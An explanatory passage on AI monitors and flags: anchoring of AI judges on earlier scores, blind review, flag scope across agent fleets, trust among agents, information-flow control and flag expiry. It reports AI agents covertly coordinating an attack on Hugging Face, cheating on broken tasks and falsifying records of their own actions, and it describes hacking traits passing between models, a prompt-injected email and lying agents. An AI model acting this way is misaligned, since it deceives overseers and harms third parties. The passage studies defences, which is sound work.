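The real pipeline flagged 58.7% of 120 test cases. The rule contributed 55.4 percentage points of that rate, which is the 94% share reported earlier. The judge contributed 11.9 points and the gate −8.7, because a component that cancels flags gets negative credit. All of the judge's credit came from flagging lawful transactions, and the gate cancelled most of those flags.

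The rule was also poor at separating illicit transactions from lawful ones. On 74 new cases that the detector had cleared, the pipeline flagged 12 of the 26 illicit transactions and 18 of the 48 lawful ones, all because of the rule. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so such a flag should barely change a recipient's assessment. The judge's quotations from regulations add little reassurance, because the pipeline confirms that each quoted passage exists but not that it applies. When the researchers replaced the relevant regulations with ones about other kinds of laundering, the usual judge still flagged 90% of the violations.

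The final flags alone would not have revealed the anchoring. When the researchers varied the score shown to the judge, the judge flagged nothing at 0.3 or below and everything at 0.7 or above. Yet the pipeline's overall flag rate changed by less than four percentage points, because the gate and the rule overrode the judge. In the earliest runs, the server had also been silently cutting off long prompts. When the researchers reproduced this fault, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of cases, but the pipeline kept flagging.

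Other pipelines may have the same weakness. Chaughule and colleagues also examined OCR-APT, a system that finds suspicious computer activity and has an AI model write a report on each attack. They gave the model 26 samples, 18 of them harmless, and it described all 26 as attacks. The test was small and used a different AI model from the original, but it suggests that the report-writing model was explaining an earlier component's choice.

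### Evidence that gives the score away

A further step is *blind review*, in which the judge reaches its verdict without seeing the earlier one. Chaughule and colleagues removed every score from the judge's prompt and found that this was not enough. Qwen 14B still flagged 72% of the lawful transactions that had high scores and 37% of the lawful ones with low scores.

The evidence revealed the scores because the investigating agent had seen them while it worked, and they affected how it searched. A simple program could tell a high-scoring case from a low-scoring one about 80% of the time using only the shape of the evidence file, where guessing would give 50%. The most useful clues were how many wallets the agent had looked up, how many of its tools had failed, and whether it had used up its permitted steps, none of which shows whether the transaction was lawful.

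The score also affected the legal research. On the written laundering cases, the pipeline's searches, which depended on the score, found 14% of the regulations relevant to each case, while searches based on the facts of the case found 52%.

Too little evidence can mislead a judge as much as too much. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate 1,247 computer security alerts, 225 of which came from a simulated attack. They tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. In four of the five, agents whose searches found no records dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. If a low score leads an investigator to search less, the judge may take the missing evidence as a sign of innocence.

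Blind review has to start when the investigator begins collecting evidence. The simplest way to do this is to give every case the same checklist of searches, whatever its score, and to allow extra searches only for reasons found in the case itself. The judge should also see which searches found nothing.

### Checking a verdict without copying it

Some reviewers have to see the earlier verdict because their job is to check it. This works badly when the reviewer is the same agent continuing from its own earlier reasoning. In one method Tsegai and colleagues tested, agents reviewed their own decisions and changed 95, correcting 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct decisions into errors. In another, the agent wrote and answered its own checking questions, and it corrected 25 decisions but made 132 correct ones wrong.

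The researchers then built a system that divides the work among three agents. The first investigates and commits to a verdict. The second challenges that verdict after seeing it and the evidence, but not the first agent's private reasoning. The third makes the final decision, and needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. It overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly.

All 31 times the reviewer overruled the investigator, it cleared a harmless alert that the investigator would have passed on, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. Still, the system as a whole missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of the five earlier methods. It sent about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts to human analysts and cost 11 cents per alert, against about 2 cents for the simplest method. The requirement for stronger grounds may have helped as much as the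 separation did. A reviewer can apparently see an earlier verdict safely if it also has the full evidence and a real chance of overturning that verdict.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ in how much anchoring they remove and how many innocent subjects they bring under suspicion. The figures in the table come from the Bitcoin pipeline, where the researchers chose the lawful test cases so that half had high detector scores, so ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms.

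| Remedy | What it leaves unsolved | Cost in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the score from the judge's prompt | The evidence may still reveal it | The judge's flags on lawful, low-scoring transactions rose from 0% to 37% with Qwen 14B, and from 0% to 100% with Llama 8B |
| Blind review from evidence collection onward | Two models may still make the same mistakes | Neither the Bitcoin nor the compliance study measured it |
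| Blind judge, with disagreements sent to people | The people may be anchored too | The share of lawful transactions that reached a person rose from 57% to 73% with Qwen 14B, and from 50% to 100% with Llama 8B |
| State where the score came from and how uncertain it is | Some judges follow it anyway | Neither study measured it |

Removing the score reveals a bad judge without improving it. Llama 8B seemed to tell risky transactions from safe ones when it had the score, but flagged everything without it. A developer can catch this before anyone relies on the judge by running it without scores on a few hundred old cases.

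Sending disagreements to people had the clearest benefit. With Qwen 14B, all eight illicit transactions in the test reached a person, compared with 45% when the judge could see the scores. Eight cases are too few to be conclusive, and the review workload can be very large. The imaginary bank's detector flagged 90 fraudsters and 999 honest customers. An equally accurate and fully independent blind judge would confirm the flags on 81 of the fraudsters and 10 of the honest customers, and disagree with the detector about the other 998 people. If staff can't review that many, the bank could drop those flags, which would miss nine fraudsters and spare 989 honest customers.

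Saying where a score came from takes little effort and should help a human reader, but it can bias an AI judge in a new way. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which AI models' agreement with the same text fell from 95% to 15% depending on which source the researchers named. It is safer to give the judge the underlying evidence and show the score's source only to whoever compares the verdicts afterwards.

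When a decision can wait, it is best to use the earlier monitor's score only to choose which cases to investigate, and to hide it from the investigator and the judge until the judge has recorded a verdict. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the judge could then see the additional context and report whether it changes the rating. Keeping both ratings shows how much the earlier score influenced the judge. Where blind review of every case would cost too much, blind review of a random sample can show how often the ordinary judge merely repeats the score. In an emergency, the system can still block immediately based on the score, with blind review afterwards.

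The stored flag should record which component decided the case and whether the investigator and the judge had seen an earlier score. If either had, a recipient should not count the verdict as an independent second opinion.

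## When a flag on one AI agent should count against others

Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of the coding agent that sent a file to an unfamiliar internet address. A blind judge has agreed with the detector that the transfer was suspicious. The company could discard that one transfer, retire the copy that made it, or shut down all thousand copies. The sensible choice depends on why the agent sent the file.

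### What the flag attaches to

A flag has to be at least as wide as the cause of the misbehaviour to remove that cause, but a wider flag stops agents, and sometimes people, that did nothing wrong.

| The flag is on | It fits when the cause is | If the cause is really wider | If the cause is really narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output | A chance error | The agent does it again | Nothing is narrower |
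| A session | Something the agent read in that conversation | The next session has the same fault | The company throws away hours of good work over one slip |
| An agent | Its own instructions, memory or tools | Other copies carry on misbehaving | The company loses a sound agent that had read one bad document |
| A model version | The model's training | Models trained on its outputs may keep the fault | Every customer loses the model because of one operator's instructions |
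| A user account | The person giving the orders | That person's other accounts stay open | A customer loses access because the model made a mistake |
| Everything derived from these | Bad content that others have reused | Nothing is wider | Sound work goes to waste because it once touched a bad source |

If hidden instructions on a web page caused the transfer, the company should flag the session and the page. If the company's own configuration makes every copy back up files to that address, the other 999 will do the same, and retiring one agent won't stop them. The company probably won't know the cause on the first day, but it can block the one session at once and check the other copies while they work, because a check barely disrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong. When an agent comes from outside, the company should also flag the operator, because the operator can replace the agent's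 identity within minutes.

### What a flag on A tells us about B

Let p be the share of agents that misbehave, and r the correlation between agents A and B. If their behaviour is unrelated, r is 0. If they always misbehave together or not at all, r is 1. Once an investigation has confirmed that A misbehaves, the probability that B does too is

p + r(1 − p)

With p = 1% and r = 0.5, this comes to 50.5%. But the company has only a flag on A. If its detector performs like the imaginary bank's, catching 90% and wrongly flagging 1%, that flag has a 47.6% chance of being right. Calling that chance q, the probability for B is

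p + r(q − p) = 1% + 0.5 × (47.6% − 1%) ≈ 24%

Suspicion about B rises by a fraction r of the rise in suspicion about A. The last column of the table shows what happens when the same detector then checks B and finds nothing, assuming its errors on the two agents are unrelated.

| Correlation | Chance that B misbehaves after a flag on A | After a clean check of B as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
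| 0.1 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 7% |

A flag on one AI agent is a strong reason to check a closely related agent, but a weak reason to keep that agent switched off after the check, unless it could do serious damage.

The company can estimate r from its own investigations. Suppose it confirms that 40 agents misbehaved, investigates one partner of each, and finds that 10 of the partners misbehaved too. That is 25%, so r is (25% − 1%) / (1 − 1%), or about 0.24. It should estimate r separately for each kind of link, since two agents that share a model may be less alike than two that read the same documents.

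Wide flags also lose their meaning in a large fleet. The detector will flag about ten agents in a fleet of 1,000 even if all of them behave well. If a single flag were enough to condemn the whole model version, a blameless version would escape with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

A flag on the version should therefore require clearly more than ten flagged agents. Even then, identical agents doing identical work may all set off the same false alarm, so someone should look at a few cases before withdrawing the model.

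### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

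These agents shared several causes of failure. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and had started looking for ways to cheat. Once in contact, they exchanged methods and gave one another assignments. Most also ran on the same model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Neither account gives the number of Sol agents in the test, so that figure doesn't show whether Sol was safer.

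The link that mattered was contact between agents. About 58% of the agents in contact with one another joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all the agents in the test did. Flagging every agent in contact for joining the attack would have been right more often than not, while flagging every agent in the test for it would nearly always have been wrong.

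Clearing the rest of the agents would have required care, because in roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale. An investigator who wants to clear an agent should use records that the agent can't alter.

### Traits that pass between related models

One model can also pick up a trait from another without being in contact with it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up, the researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes develops a preference for cats too. The numbers never mention cats, so a filter that searches the training data for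 suspicious content finds nothing to remove.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose histories they knew exactly. They trained thousands of students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from ordinary models. The table shows the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, which would rarely exceed about 4% by chance.

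| How teacher and student are related | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can therefore transfer between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. Tang and colleagues also found that some models pass on a preference well but acquire one poorly, so swapping teacher and student can change the result a lot. A flag on a teacher is a reason to test its students, but a flag on a student is much weaker evidence against the teacher, which may never have had the trait.

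Models can pass on harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used a teacher with a tendency to hack during a task, and students trained only on numbers it generated tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a trait can also pass from an AI judge to a student through the judge's scores, though only for some traits and students. A developer that finds a fault in a judge should therefore retest any model that learned from its scores.

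Researchers disagree about the cause of subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA by training all of a model's weights. Whatever the cause, a developer deciding which flags a model should inherit needs to know which model it started from, which models' outputs it trained on, and which judges scored it.

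### How agents treat a teammate that has failed

Agents that work in teams also form their own suspicions. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured these suspicions by making agents pay to check one another's work.

Four agents must escape a room using a four-part password. Each agent can solve one part. For the other parts, it sees only which teammates have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, but a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. An agent that escapes keeps its remaining coins as its score.

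One AI model plays three of the agents, and the fourth, D, follows a script that decides when it gives a wrong answer. The others are not told about D's errors and have to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a volunteer. Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with agents that ran on the same model but remembered nothing, so that the model's natural caution would not be mistaken for distrust.

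| Model | Checks per game with no memory | With a reliable D | After D fails in the first game | Share of checks aimed at D: no memory → after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% → 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% → 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% → 20% |
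| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% → 22% |

The four larger models learned within a few games to stop checking a reliable partner. After a failure, trust came back more slowly, and most models had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the end of the eleven games. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed their checks at D, the agent that had failed. Chen writes that the two Claude models suspected the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. The table supports this for Opus, but Sonnet checked no more after one early failure than it did with a reliable partner. When D failed twice in the middle of a run, Sonnet became more suspicious and made 2.9 checks per game.

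The timing of the failures also mattered. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in the first two games, but only 24% when D failed in the first and fifth. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. The Claude models can evidently single out a culprit too, if it fails twice in a row. Chen suggests that agents remember a partner as a short story, and that two failures in a row make a clearer story than two spread apart.

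That response may be backwards. Two failures in a row often share one cause, such as a server fault, in which case they are no stronger evidence of a bad partner than a single failure. Two failures weeks apart are more likely to be independent. An operator who finds that one outage caused a run of errors should tell the other agents, or correct the summaries those agents carry from task to task.

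Constant suspicion was also dangerous in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates more than any other model, but its agents' survival rate was only 44%, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all the Flash agents that died did so because nobody had volunteered. But the game penalizes delay heavily, and a team that reviews medical records might benefit from working more slowly. The samples were also small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures and five with a reliable partner. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, and developers have since released newer models.

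In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which the best decision can be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of them. The other six models often paid for checks that were not worth the price. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to check anyone, Claude Sonnet 5 bought a check in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. More than half of the needless checks could not have improved any later decision, even if they had been free. Before an agent checks a teammate because of a flag, it should be able to name a result that would change its next step.

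### Scoring suspects in a team

A designer can instead have a separate program score how suspicious each agent is. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called STAR. After each round of discussion, an AI model judges whether each sentence an agent wrote is true and assigns a confidence value to each judgment. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence values for the sentences judged false, so two such sentences with values of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 1.3. If the score exceeds a threshold, STAR corrects those sentences before the other agents read them and excludes the agent from the final vote.

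Because the score is a sum, an honest agent that writes twenty sentences has more chances to look suspicious than one that writes three. Dividing by the number of sentences would solve this, but a dishonest agent could then hide one false sentence among many true ones.

Luo and colleagues tested STAR on teams of five agents, two of them malicious, using three AI models and three sets of questions. On average, undefended teams answered 33% of the questions correctly. Leaving out the suspects' votes raised this to 45%, correcting their sentences raised it to 64%, and doing both raised it to 70%. Most of the benefit came from flagging false statements rather than the agents that made them. STAR caught more than 70% of the malicious agents in every setting, but that measure doesn't count the honest agents it suspected. STAR also doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

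Honest agents that repeat a lie need different treatment from the agent that invented it. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "infected" if it began with a right answer and changed to the attacker's. The system estimates how likely each agent is to be an attacker, and how likely it is to be infected, from its messages and from who talks to whom. It replaces attackers with copies of a trusted agent, but keeps infected agents and corrects what they write. In one test with GPT-4o mini, attacks through malicious tools succeeded 67.5% of the time with no defence, 13.1% with a defence that looked only for attackers, and 2.1% with INFA-GUARD.

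The system also uses guilt by association. An infected agent must have got the falsehood from somewhere, so if none of its neighbours looks suspicious, the system either clears the agent or rates the neighbours as more suspicious. This makes sense if falsehoods come only from attackers, but AI agents also make mistakes, and an ordinary mistake could cast suspicion on every agent nearby. If an agent is linked to a suspect in a real deployment, operators should check that agent's own messages before replacing it.

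### False evidence after the liar has gone

After an attacker is removed, the other agents still have the information it gave them. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave teams of five agents stories in which characters move an object. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. In 120 stories with each of three AI models, most of the team reached the right answer 72.5% of the time when every agent was honest, but only 14.2% of the time when one agent that had seen the last move lied about it.

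In a test with GPT-5.5 only, the researchers then had the liar leave before the discussion began. The remaining four agents got 93 of the 120 stories right when the liar left without testifying, but 37 when it gave its false testimony first, even though another agent had also seen the last move and reported it truthfully. By the last round, 273 honest agents were still citing the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted it.

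More discussion didn't solve the problem. In teams where the liar stayed, agents that had received both the true and the false account voted for the truth less than 45% of the time across the three models. Adding three observers with no evidence of their own reduced agreement on the false answer by 90%, but it also reduced agreement on the right one.

When a monitor flags an agent for lying, it should also flag the agent's testimony and every conclusion that relies on it. The team can then work out its answer again without that testimony, but only if each message lists the testimony it relies on.

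### Labels that follow the data

*Information-flow control*, a long-established computer security technique, keeps such a record automatically. Every piece of data carries a label, and anything made from several pieces takes the least trusted label among them. If an agent summarizes a trusted spreadsheet and an untrusted email together, the summary is untrusted. Labels can also protect secrets, so that a summary of two documents may go only to people allowed to read both.

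*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to an attacker. Once the agent reads it, everything in the conversation becomes untrusted, and a fixed rule prevents the agent from emailing anyone outside the company. The rule works even if no monitor notices the malicious instruction, because it depends on where the email came from.

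The weakness of this method is that labels accumulate. Suppose an agent reads 20 documents during a task and each has a 2% chance of carrying a suspect label. The chance that its final answer carries one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

After 100 documents it is 87%. Eventually nearly everything is suspect and the labels no longer help anyone decide what to check.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, slows this down by hiding untrusted data from the main AI model. It stores an untrusted email under a name such as "email 3", and the main model can pass the email on by name without reading it. If the main model needs a fact from the email, a second model with no tools reads it and replies in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. A yes or no can't contain a new instruction, though it can still be wrong.

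CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the work. It runs the agent's plan as a restricted program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes. But according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), which presents an alternative, the labels disappear once a value enters the AI model's conversation, for example in a summary.

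Both systems prevent some legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks with planted attacks, strict rules of this kind reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 30%. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable rules. With those rules, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the rules switched off, the extra machinery made it complete 6.3% fewer. Better designs can recover some of the lost work. With the rules in force, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL did.

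Some of the loss comes from labels that should never have spread. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examined calls to AI models in open-source programs and found that 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. The usual rule passes their labels to the output anyway. Their tool measures how much the model attends to each input as it writes, and learns from examples which inputs the model uses. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it ruled out 44–66% of those that didn't. In a test with an AI agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels and let no attack through. A 1% miss rate may still be too high if an attacker can try thousands of times, so an operator should keep the usual, stricter rule for actions such as payments.

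Labels can also miss an influence or flag one that isn't there. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tool, tested FIDES and found that it missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted data had indirectly affected the agent's choices. FIDES also flagged 94 of 140 cases in which untrusted data had no influence on the agent's action.

Labels never disappear on their own, so somebody has to clear them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes *endorsement*, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose. A person often makes that decision, but people who have to approve every action soon start clicking "yes" without reading. It is better to ask them rarely and about one item at a time. A reviewer at the coding company who has read and tested a function from the suspect session can endorse that function for release. The rest of the session's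 code keeps its label until someone has checked it.

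## Letting flags expire

Reviewers who clear flags one at a time will always have a backlog, so a system also needs a rule for ending flags that nobody has challenged. A flag with a *fixed end date* lapses on a day set in advance, whatever the subject has done since. Under *periodic review*, somebody rechecks the flag from time to time and decides whether to keep it. *Decay* gradually reduces the flag's weight until it no longer changes any decision.

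A fixed expiry date costs almost nothing to run, and the flagged person can easily check when it falls, but it is the same for a careless borrower and a professional swindler. A reviewer can tell them apart, but review takes staff time. Gradually reducing a flag's weight is automatic and can happen at different speeds for different flags, but it helps only if recipients can use a score rather than a plain yes or no.

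### Seven years on a credit report

US law sets fixed end dates for most negative items in credit reports. The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, gives these limits.

| Item | How long it may appear | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years | The date of the court's order |
| Civil suits, civil judgments and arrests | 7 years, or until the legal deadline for suing passes, if that is later | The date of the record |
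| Paid tax liens | 7 years | The date of payment |
| Debts in collection or written off | 7 years | 180 days after the borrower fell behind |
| Most other negative items | 7 years | The date of the item |
| Criminal convictions | No limit | |

The limits apply only to what a credit bureau reports. A bureau may keep older items, and the law lets it report them when somebody applies for a loan or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays at least $75,000. Looking further back is reasonable when more money is at stake. But Congress last raised those amounts in 1996, and inflation has since pushed many ordinary mortgages and salaries above them, so the limits protect fewer people than they used to.

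The statute gives no reason for the usual seven-year limit, and Congress has changed other limits. It cut the limit for bankruptcies from 14 years to 10 in 1978 and abolished a seven-year limit for convictions in 1998.

### When the clock starts again

How well a time limit works depends on the date it runs from. Suppose a borrower misses a payment on 1 January 2020 and never catches up. The lender sends the debt to a collector, who sells it to another collector in 2024. If the new owner could count the seven-year limit from the day it bought the debt, the item would stay on credit reports until 2031, and a further sale in 2030 would keep it there until 2037.

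Congress closed this gap in 1996 by tying the seven-year period to the missed payments that led to the collection. This borrower's period runs from the end of June 2020 to the end of June 2027, however many times the debt changes hands. A borrower who catches up and later falls behind again starts a new period, which is fair because the second lapse is new behaviour.

Copied flags have the same problem. If the second bank in Helen Marsh's story dates each flag by its nightly download, her flag will never appear more than a day old, so no time limit will end it. The insurer's "high risk" mark also has a later date than the flag it came from. A deleted flag that returns from an uncorrected copy may also look new.

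Every copy of a flag should therefore keep the date of the original event, and a flag derived from another should expire no later than its source unless the recipient has found new evidence. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* similarly advises security teams that publish signs of an attack to include the date when somebody last confirmed each one was active. Recipients can then judge how old a sign is, however many organisations have passed it on.

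### Reviews that come too late

The US terrorist watchlist relies on periodic review, and the government says it reviews the entries for Americans every year. In January 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the federal body that oversees counterterrorism work, recommended more formal and consistent reviews. According to Just Security, the board wanted set procedures for checking that entries are current and accurate, and for removing people who no longer belong on the list. For Americans, it also wanted reviewers to test the reliability of the evidence more actively and to consider facts in the person's favour.

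The board found that the government "prioritizes acquiring new terrorism information over reviewing the existing information". It also reported that about a third of the 268 listed Americans who filed complaints in 2022 and 2023 were removed from the list. If the yearly reviews had been catching outdated entries, fewer of those complaints should have succeeded. But the complaints may have revealed new facts, and people listed on weak evidence may be more likely to complain.

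The workload is a large part of the difficulty. If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing the roughly 6,000 Americans on the list once a year would take 3,000 hours, less than two full-time jobs. Reviewing the whole list of more than a million people would take about 280 staff.

With a workload like that, it matters what happens to an entry that nobody reviews in time. If it stays until a reviewer removes it, a backlog harms innocent people by keeping them flagged. Letting entries lapse unless a reviewer renews them means that suspects can drop off the list during a backlog, and busy reviewers may renew everything without reading it. A third option is to reduce the consequences of an overdue entry. For example, someone on the No Fly List whose renewal was late could be allowed to fly after extra screening until a reviewer had looked at the case.

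Removal isn't final either. Just Security points out that the government can put people back on the No Fly List on much the same basis as before, and Rahinah Ibrahim was put back in the watchlist database twice after the Screening Center had removed her. Anyone who relists a person should have to state what has changed since the removal.

### Half-lives

Decay needs no reviewer. In its commonest form, *exponential decay*, a flag loses the same share of its weight in each period, and the time it takes to lose half is its *half-life*, h. After a time t,

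weight = starting weight × 2^(−t/h)

A flag that starts at 100 with a half-life of 30 days is worth 50 after 30 days, 25 after 60 and 12.5 after 90. It never quite reaches zero, so the system also needs a cutoff below which it ignores the flag. The time until then is

t = h × log₂(starting weight / cutoff)

With a cutoff of 10, this flag lasts about 100 days.

Exponential decay is the right choice when a problem has the same chance of ending every day. If owners clean up 10% of the remaining infected computers each day, the chance that a flagged computer is still infected halves about every 6.6 days, so the flag's weight should halve at the same rate. Other problems end suddenly. An AI agent can change overnight when its operator replaces the underlying model, and the operator should then retest it rather than wait for the old flag to fade.

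### Flags on internet addresses

Exponential decay fits internet addresses badly. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, designed a different curve for MISP, free software that security teams use to exchange warning signs such as malicious addresses and files. An attacker will probably keep using an address for the first few hours after somebody spots it. As more organisations block it, the attacker moves elsewhere, and the internet provider may give the address to an ordinary customer, who then gets blocked. An address's score should therefore be able to fall slowly at first and then quickly, and reach zero on a chosen day, neither of which is possible with exponential decay.

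Their formula is

score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

where t is the time since the last sighting, τ is the flag's lifetime and δ is the decay speed. If δ is 1, the score falls in a straight line. A smaller δ delays most of the fall and a larger one brings it forward. The table shows a flag with a base score of 80 and a lifetime of seven days, next to exponential decay with a half-life of two days.

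| Day | Exponential | MISP, δ = 1.8 | MISP, δ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 57 | 53 | 78 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 72 |
| 4 | 20 | 21 | 51 |
| 6 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Anyone who copies settings from the paper should check them first. Mokaddem and colleagues wanted one such score to halve in two days and gave δ as 0.55, but 0.55 is the value of 1/δ, so δ should be about 1.8. With δ at 0.55, the score takes almost five days to halve.

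The best lifetime for a flag depends on what it marks. A file's *hash*, a fingerprint computed from its contents, doesn't pass to an innocent owner as an address can, so Mokaddem and colleagues suggest a lifetime of two months for a flag on a hash. Its score falls slowly at first and takes about 49 days to halve.

How long a flag stays active also depends on its base score. According to MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), a label for a completely reliable source is worth 100, and one for a source that is not usually reliable is worth 25. The security vendor ELLIO, in its *MISP Decay Model*, suggests a lifetime of 90 days, a decay speed of 0.4 and a cutoff of 30. With these settings, a flag that starts at 100 stays active for 78 days and one that starts at 50 for 62 days, while one that starts at 25 is never active.

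Mokaddem and colleagues tried the method on phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Their data covered 583,783 web addresses and almost a year of sightings. Excluding unusually long-lived pages, about half were gone after three days and 90% after five, so they set the flag lifetime to five days. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60% of the removals were correct and 40% came too early. The published decay speed for this test seems to be inverted. If the simulation used it, the scores fell faster than intended, which could explain some of the early removals.

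Each new sighting restores the full score. That makes sense when the sighting is a fresh attack, but MISP also accepts sightings from software that merely detects a flagged address. Suppose an innocent customer inherits the address and uses it every day. If the software reports each connection as a sighting, the flag will never expire, because the flag makes the software look for that address.

CIRCL's *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), a presentation from the Luxembourg security centre where most of the formula's designers worked, proposes two improvements. A false-positive report would lower the score, and a new sighting would add to the score instead of resetting it, so one stray match would count for less than a surge. A stricter rule would let a flag gain weight only from new evidence of harm, not from a match.

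### How an AI agent's bad ratings fade

Cairn, a reputation service for AI agents, follows that stricter rule. An agent can look up a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and rate it afterwards from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). Looking up a score doesn't strengthen it. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service calculates its scores.

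Cairn keeps two counts for each subject, α for good evidence and β for bad. Together they define a *Beta distribution*, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Both counts start at 1. A rating s with weight w changes them to

α + ws and β + w(1 − s)

The weight is 1 if the rater used the subject directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it. Whatever a count has gained above 1 then decays with a half-life of three days. To produce a score, Cairn calculates

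average: μ = α / (α + β)

remaining evidence: n = (α − 1) + (β − 1)

confidence: c = n / (n + 3)

score = cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5

The last line pulls the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. If a new agent receives one rating of 0 at full weight, β rises to 2, the average falls to 1/3 and the confidence is 1/4. The score is

0.25 × 0.333 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.458

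A single hostile or mistaken rating therefore does little damage. Five at once are more serious, but they too fade if no others follow.

| Days after five ratings of 0 | Remaining evidence | Average | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

The confidence matters as much as the score, because an agent with a long and mediocre record could also score 0.48. Recipients also have to look up the score again each time, because a recipient that saved the 0.28 on the first day will still have 0.28 on the ninth.

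Good ratings fade just as quickly. By default, Cairn recommends only subjects with a confidence of at least 0.3. Two perfect ratings give a new agent a confidence of 0.4, but this falls below 0.3 in less than two days, so an honest agent with few customers will keep disappearing from the recommendations. A three-day half-life suits busy online services that can break at any moment, but it would be useless for mortgage applicants, who may not apply again for ten years.

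### What exclusion hides

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations where some agents always gave wrong answers. They measured detection by *F1*, which combines *precision*, the share of flags that are right, with *recall*, the share of bad agents that get a flag:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

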